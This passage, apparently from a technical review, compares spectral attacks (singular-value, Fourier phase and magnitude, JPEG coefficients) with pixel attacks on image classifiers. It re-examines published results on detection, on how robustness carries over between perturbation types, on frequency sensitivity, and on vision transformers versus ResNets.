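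Kumar's detector measures the absolute energy in the tail of an image's singular values. It adds up the squared singular values that are normally below 1% of the largest one, and flags an image if the sum falls outside the range of the middle 90% of clean training images. It caught every attacked digit at budgets of 0.01 to 0.3, for three attacks including PGD. On CIFAR-10 it caught 90% of attacked images at the two smaller budgets and 78% to 81% at the largest. It also flagged about 10% of clean images on both datasets. These results show that attacks add measurable energy to the tail, but random noise would also trigger the detector, and it ignores changes in the leading values.

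Li, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Singular Regularization with Information Bottleneck Improves Model's Adversarial Robustness*, tried a more direct test. They took attacked CIFAR-10 images, kept the singular vectors, and put back the singular values of the clean originals:

$$\hat U\hat S\hat V^T\;\longrightarrow\;\hat U S\hat V^T$$

The researchers tested ResNet-18 networks that they had trained with four kinds of adversarial training. The swap raised robust accuracy only slightly against PGD, but it raised it a lot against Auto-attack and against PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss in place of the usual one. They infer that PGD's effect is split equally between singular values and singular vectors, while the effect of the other two attacks is mainly in the singular values.

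We don't need that explanation for the PGD result. To first order, the swap undoes only the diagonal of $M$. For a perturbation unrelated to the image, the diagonal holds 32 of the 1,024 entries and about 3% of the energy. The swap removes more where the clean singular values are close to zero, but it may still leave most of the perturbation in place. We would therefore expect a small recovery regardless of where the attack acted.

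The larger gains may reflect how far each attack pushes an image past the decision boundary. Ordinary PGD keeps raising the loss after the label has changed. One of Auto-attack's four components searches for the smallest change that succeeds, and some versions of the Carlini–Wagner loss give no benefit for pushing further once the label is wrong. An image that is barely misclassified can recover its correct label after almost any small edit. The comparison lacks the natural control, a random edit of the same L2 norm.

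An experiment by Li and colleagues fits this reading. They trained a small filter to clean attacked images and placed it in front of a ResNet-18 without the attacker's knowledge. Accuracy rose from 51.28% to 52.80% under 20-step PGD, from 47.43% to 54.65% under Auto-attack, and from 49.53% to 61.44% under the Carlini–Wagner version. The Carlini–Wagner attack went from being among the stronger ones to being the weakest, as it would if its successes were marginal. However, the filter doesn't test singular values cleanly, because it alters Fourier coefficients as a substitute, and the checkerboard and the diagonal line show that the two are not interchangeable. Li and colleagues also observe that the filter removes fine detail, so part of the gain may come from blurring.

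In these data, relative changes are largest among the trailing singular values, and attacks add some energy there in absolute terms. It is unknown whether they add more than unstructured noise would, and no experiment here shows that they single out the leading values. The answer may also differ between models. Liu and colleagues' histograms show relative changes clustering more tightly around zero for an adversarially trained ImageNet network than for ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the network resists changes in sensitive directions. However, the same histogram would appear if the perturbation had shifted towards the leading patterns, where an equal absolute change is a smaller fraction of the singular value. That explanation would agree with the truncation results of Jere and colleagues. Measuring the share of energy in the leading block of $M$ on both kinds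 of network would distinguish between the two explanations.

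## Whether resistance to one kind of perturbation carries over to the other

If spectral attacks expose a separate weakness, some models that resist pixel attacks well should do badly against spectral ones. Savostianova and colleagues ran the pixel attack PGD and their own low-rank attack on the same eight adversarially trained networks. They don't discuss how the networks rank, but their results let us compare the rankings under the two attacks. The table gives the share of images whose label stayed the same. It uses the strongest version of the low-rank attack, which has rank 10% and the same nuclear norm as PGD.

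| Dataset | Model | PGD | Low-rank attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Liu2023 | 0.675 | 0.568 |
| ImageNet | Engstrom2019 | 0.425 | 0.265 |
| ImageNet | Salman2020 | 0.399 | 0.237 |
| ImageNet | Wong2020 | 0.304 | 0.146 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang2023 | 0.850 | 0.718 |
| CIFAR-10 | Augustin2020 | 0.813 | 0.675 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rebuffi2021 | 0.801 | 0.679 |
| CIFAR-10 | Rice2020 | 0.698 | 0.508 |

The ImageNet models rank in the same order under both attacks. On CIFAR-10, only Augustin2020 and Rebuffi2021 swap places, so 11 of the 12 same-dataset pairs keep their order.

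The differences behind the swap are close to the smallest that 5,000 images can detect. A score near 0.8 has a standard error of about 0.6 percentage points, and the difference between two independent scores of that size has a standard error of about 0.8 points. Augustin2020's lead of 1.2 points under PGD is about 1.5 standard errors, and Rebuffi2021's lead of 0.4 points under the low-rank attack is less than half of one. But chance may not fully explain the swap, because both models saw the same images, which usually makes the difference more precise. If they disagreed on 10% of the images, for example, the standard error of the difference would be about 0.45 points. Rebuffi2021 also leads at every rank from 10% to 50% when the nuclear norms are equal, by up to 1.2 points, but at no rank when the L2 norms are equal.

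The budget is another possible cause. If PGD spreads its perturbation over more patterns on Augustin2020 than on Rebuffi2021, matching the nuclear norm makes the low-rank attack on Augustin2020 larger in L2 norm.

The same data show that training on pixel perturbations also protects against low-rank attacks. At equal nuclear norm, the undefended CIFAR-10 network kept 0.2% of its labels, while the defended ones kept 51% to 72%. On ImageNet, the undefended network kept 0.1% and the defended ones 15% to 57%. Savostianova and colleagues left training on low-rank perturbations to future work, so they did not test whether it protects against pixel attacks.

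### Pixel training against frequency attacks

Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, tested many more combinations of training and attack. One attack ran PGD on the cosine coefficients that JPEG uses, with a limit on the largest change to any coefficient. The others were L-infinity, L2 and L1 pixel attacks (L1 limits the sum of the absolute changes) and an elastic attack that warps the picture. They trained ResNet-50 networks on a hundred ImageNet classes against each attack at several sizes, then tested every network against all 32 combinations of attack and size.

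The attacks were matched by damage instead of by norm. For each attack, the smallest size barely lowered the accuracy of a network trained against it, and the largest either lowered it substantially or produced images that could confuse people. Networks trained with L2 attacks did slightly worse against L-infinity attacks than networks trained with L-infinity attacks, but better against all the other attacks, including the JPEG attack.

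Geometry offers a partial explanation. Suppose the attacker may change each of $n$ cosine coefficients by at most $c$. The perturbation's L2 norm is then at most $c\sqrt n$, and no pixel changes by more than about $7c$. A network that resisted every perturbation within its training budget $\epsilon$ would therefore also resist every such frequency attack up to

$$c=\frac{\epsilon}{\sqrt n}\ \text{ after L2 training},\qquad c\approx\frac{\epsilon}{7}\ \text{ after L-infinity training.}$$

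Kang and colleagues compare an L2 budget of 4,800 with an L-infinity budget of 16, both in brightness steps. With $n$ = 150,528, the L2 budget would cover coefficient changes of up to 12.4 steps, and the L-infinity budget only 2.3. This calculation ignores JPEG's colour conversion and rounding, and in practice training doesn't make a classifier robust to every change within its budget. Still, the calculation shows how two pixel defences can differ against a frequency attack even if neither has a weakness specific to frequencies.

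A follow-up benchmark, which Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) present in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, adds attacks that simulate fog and snow, and one that overlays striped Gabor noise and optimises properties such as its orientation and bandwidth. This Gabor attack is unrelated to the Gabor-frame budget of Kouni and colleagues. The benchmark scores a model against attack $A$ at six sizes:

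$$\mathrm{UAR}(A)=100\times\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6}\mathrm{ATA}(A,\epsilon_k)}$$

Acc is the model's accuracy under the attack, and ATA is the best accuracy that adversarial training against the same attack achieved. A score near 100 means the model does about as well as one trained against that attack. The last column below averages the scores for six attacks that the models did not train on: L1, elastic, JPEG, fog, snow and Gabor.

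| Training attack and budget | L-infinity score | L2 score | Average over six other attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| L-infinity, 4 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| L-infinity, 16 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| L-infinity, 32 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| L2, 2,400 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| L-infinity 16 and L2 4,800 together | 81.5 | 87.9 | 50.9 |

The model trained at 16 does better than the one trained at 4 against L-infinity attacks but worse against the six other attacks, so the ranking depends on the attack. But only two of those six are frequency attacks, and the model trained at 16 also scores lower against L2, an ordinary pixel attack. Heavy L-infinity training seems to specialise the model to one norm, so poor results against a spectral attack do not by themselves show a spectral weakness.

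L2 training substantially improved robustness to every attack except fog, but it still fell well short of training for a particular attack, which produces scores above 80 on that attack. Resistance to one frequency attack also doesn't guarantee resistance to another. AugMix, a method that trains on random mixtures of ordinary image edits, raised a ResNet-50's Gabor score from 4.9 to 11.1 but left its JPEG score at 1.8.

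*Proper Network Interpretability Helps Adversarial Robustness in Classification* (2020) reports results for each attack separately on a small CIFAR-10 network. The table gives accuracy in percent. The three JPEG attacks differ in the norm that limits the coefficients. PGD training and TRADES both use pixel attacks.

| Training | JPEG, L-infinity | JPEG, L2 | JPEG, L1 | Gabor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
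| Ordinary | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 12.5 |
| PGD | 46.0 | 38.0 | 23.0 | 19.0 |
| TRADES | 42.5 | 30.0 | 7.0 | 22.0 |

Pixel training protected considerably against the JPEG attacks, but the gain against the Gabor attack is less certain. Every figure is a multiple of half a percentage point, which suggests a test set of about 200 images. At that size, the Gabor gain of 6.5 points is less than two standard errors. The difference between PGD training and TRADES under the L1 version is too large to be explained by sampling error, so two pixel defences can differ greatly in how well they protect against the same frequency attack.

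Changing the training objective can also improve carry-over without any spectral training. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* (2022) adds a penalty on how much a model's features vary between attacked versions of the same image. Its CIFAR-10 models trained only on pixel attacks, but the penalty also improved their accuracy against two JPEG attacks, elastic warping, and attacks with a perceptual budget.

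### Training on spectral attacks

There is less evidence on whether spectral training protects against pixel attacks. Kang and colleagues included networks trained on the JPEG attack in their first study, but their written conclusions concern elastic and L2 training. Strong elastic training improved accuracy against strong elastic attacks and reduced it against all the others, both pixel and JPEG. Elastic attacks move pixels around and have no frequency limit, so this result provides little evidence about JPEG training.

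The geometry also suggests that resistance to spectral perturbations gives partial protection against pixel perturbations. In an 8-by-8 block, changing every pixel by at most $\epsilon$ can change a cosine coefficient by up to $8\epsilon$. A network that resisted all coefficient changes up to $c$ would therefore resist all pixel changes up to $c/8$. Larger pixel changes can exceed the coefficient limit used in training.

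Restricting training to part of the spectrum gives narrower protection, as with the models trained on single frequencies. Training on low-pass images without any attack gave almost no resistance to PGD.

*Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) also includes models trained on JPEG, elastic and other attacks, and tests each model against many attacks. A single model's accuracy varies widely from attack to attack. This experiment is still missing for newer spectral attacks, such as the Gabor-frame attack.

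### Frequency noise and everyday damage

Adversarial training can also make a model less robust at some frequencies. Yin and colleagues mapped the sensitivity of CIFAR-10 networks to single waves of L2 norm 4. The ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. The adversarially trained network made far fewer at high frequencies but slightly more at the very lowest. With random noise of L2 norm 8 confined to a narrow low-frequency band, the adversarially trained network's error rate was more than twice the ordinary network's.

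Other measurements show the same broad pattern. According to *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023), Tsuzuku and Sato found in 2019 that adversarially trained models are sensitive to low-frequency noise. *A Spectral Perspective towards Understanding and Improving Adversarial Robustness* compared such maps on several datasets and found adversarially trained models less sensitive at most frequencies, so the loss of robustness at the lowest frequencies comes with a gain over most of the spectrum.

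These maps measure average rather than worst-case sensitivity. The waves are also eight times the usual L2 attack budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, so a model that fails on them may still resist smaller low-frequency attacks. Sharma, Ding and Brubaker found more direct evidence of a low-frequency weakness in defended ImageNet models, since their attack followed the gradient.

Yin and colleagues also tested 15 kinds of image damage, such as blur, noise and simulated weather. They conclude that adversarial training improves robustness to high-frequency damage but reduces robustness to low-frequency damage. The table shows some of the resulting accuracies in percent, averaged over five levels of severity. The last two columns give the drop from each model's accuracy on clean images.

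| Images | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Loss, ordinary | Loss, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.3 | 87.3 | – | – |
| Glass blur | 56.8 | 80.2 | 39.5 | 7.1 |
| Shot noise | 67.7 | 82.8 | 28.5 | 4.5 |
| Gaussian blur | 72.7 | 82.1 | 23.5 | 5.1 |
| Contrast | 82.3 | 77.0 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Brightness | 94.9 | 87.1 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Fog | 90.0 | 72.6 | 6.3 | 14.6 |

The adversarially trained model is nine points less accurate on undamaged images, which accounts for much of the apparent harm. Of the 15 kinds of damage, only fog lowers its accuracy more than it lowers the ordinary model's. But the effect can be larger at high severity than the averages show. Yin and colleagues cite an earlier result in which adversarial training lowered accuracy on the most severe contrast change from 85.66% to 55.29%.

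Fog is also a counterexample to explanations based on frequency alone. Yin and colleagues made random noise with the same average strength as fog at every frequency and trained a network on it. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves, as expected. But its accuracy on the most severe fog was 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network, and it did worse even on the lightest fog. Training on one kind of damage can therefore make a model worse at handling another with the same average spectrum. Fog changes many frequencies together in a way that depends on the picture, whereas the noise changes each one independently. Yin and colleagues suggest a further reason, that networks can learn to ignore high frequencies more easily than low ones because natural images contain less information at high frequencies.

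### Transformers against convolutional networks

The clearest change in model rankings comes from Kim, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers in the Spectral Perspective*. They compared two ResNets with several vision transformers, none of them adversarially trained. Their attack can change an image's pixels, its Fourier magnitudes (the strength of each wave) or its Fourier phases (the position of each wave's crests). With $M$ for the magnitudes and $\phi$ for the phases, the attacked image is

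$$X'=\mathcal F^{-1}\big\{(M\odot\delta_{\text{mag}})\,e^{i(\phi+\delta_{\text{phase}})}\big\}+\delta_{\text{pixel}}$$

before clipping. Here $\mathcal F^{-1}$ converts the waves back to pixels. In the main experiments only one of the three perturbations is active at a time. The attacker adjusts it to raise the classification loss while paying a penalty for L2 distance from the original.

Kim and colleagues compare success rates at equal peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). For pixel values from 0 to 1,

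$$\mathrm{PSNR}=20\log_{10}\frac{1}{\text{root-mean-square pixel change}}$$

so 40 decibels corresponds to a typical change of about 2.6 brightness steps and 50 decibels to 0.8. For pictures of one size, equal PSNR means equal L2 norm. This is a much fairer comparison than most spectral studies make. The results were similar with three perceptual scores.

Pixel attacks worked best on the ResNets, while phase attacks worked best on the standard vision transformers and on Swin, a transformer that processes the image in shifted windows. Where attacks succeeded fairly often, the transformers were at least as robust as the ResNets to pixel attacks but less robust to magnitude and phase attacks. Above about 45 to 50 decibels, where the perturbations are very small, several transformers were about as robust as the ResNets to the spectral attacks.

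Training also affected the result. DeiT-S, a transformer that learned partly by imitating a convolutional network, behaved more like a ResNet and was most vulnerable to pixel attacks. Like the other transformers, a version trained without this imitation was more vulnerable to phase attacks.

By the argument about nested sets, if a phase attack is stronger than a pixel attack at equal L2 norm, the pixel search missed good perturbations. Kim and colleagues report two further results that could not occur if the searches were perfect. First, an attack that could change pixels, magnitudes and phases all at once did no better than the pixel attack alone, even on the transformers for which phase attacks had done better. This combined attack includes every phase attack as a special case. Second, a phase attack on ResNet-50 was stronger when limited to high frequencies than when it could change the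 whole spectrum.

The optimiser settings may contribute to the reversal. Kim and colleagues used the Adam optimiser with a learning rate of 0.005 for all attacks. In a pixel attack, Adam's first update changes nearly every pixel by 0.005, which already lowers the PSNR to 46 decibels. In a phase attack, a step of the same size is a small rotation. Running the pixel attack with several learning rates and restarts would show how much of the reversal remains.

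Kim and colleagues explain the transformers' weakness differently. They followed a straight line in pixel space from each original image to its attacked version and measured how sharply the model's features changed direction. For two transformers, the features turned abruptly on the way to pixel-attacked images but only slightly on the way to phase-attacked ones. The gentler turns could make the phase attack easier to find, and would also explain why pixel PGD, which follows the local gradient, can miss a perturbation it could have used.

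Some evidence suggests that the attacks also affect different features. Phase attacks changed images mainly at high frequencies for ResNet-50 and at low frequencies for the other models. In a test without an attack, Kim and colleagues combined the magnitudes of one image with the phases of another. ViT-B, a standard vision transformer, assigned the combined image to the class of the phase image 33.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. They also compared DeiT-S's attention maps before and after each attack, at about 50 decibels. The average correlation was 0.918 for pixel attacks and 0.886 for phase attacks, so phase attacks disturbed attention more. These numbers don't show whether the two attacks moved attention to different places.

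### Do the attacks fool the same images?

Model rankings can stay the same while each attack fools different images. If PGD fools a share $f_A$ of the images, a spectral attack fools $f_B$, and at least one of them fools $f_{A\cup B}$, then the share that both fool is

$$f_{A\cap B}=f_A+f_B-f_{A\cup B}$$

Savostianova and colleagues report $f_A$ and $f_B$ but not $f_{A\cup B}$, so their results only bound the overlap, meaning the share of images on which both attacks succeeded. On Wong2020, PGD changed 69.6% of the labels, and the rank-10% attack with equal nuclear norm changed 85.4%. The overlap must therefore be at least 55.0% of the images, or 79% of PGD's successes. This minimum is below the 59.4% expected if the attacks had succeeded independently. On Wang2023, where the rates were 15.0% and 28.2%, the overlap could be anything from zero to all of PGD's successes.

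Calculating how often both attacks succeed on the same image requires one more number for each model, the share of images it classifies correctly under both attacks. *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks* reports this kind of combined accuracy for pixel attacks paired with JPEG attacks, but not the accuracy under each JPEG attack alone, which the calculation also requires.

The overlap between two PGD runs is a baseline for the overlap between PGD and a spectral attack. Suppose each PGD run fools the classifier on 30% of the images, and at least one of the two does so on 32%. Both runs then succeed on the same 28%. If a spectral attack also succeeds on 30% and shares 28% with PGD, it differs from PGD no more than two PGD runs differ from each other. If it shares only 15%, half of its successes are on images where PGD failed. More PGD restarts within the same L2 and L-infinity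 budgets could then show whether no pixel perturbation within those budgets fools the classifier on those images, or whether such perturbations exist but are hard for PGD to find.
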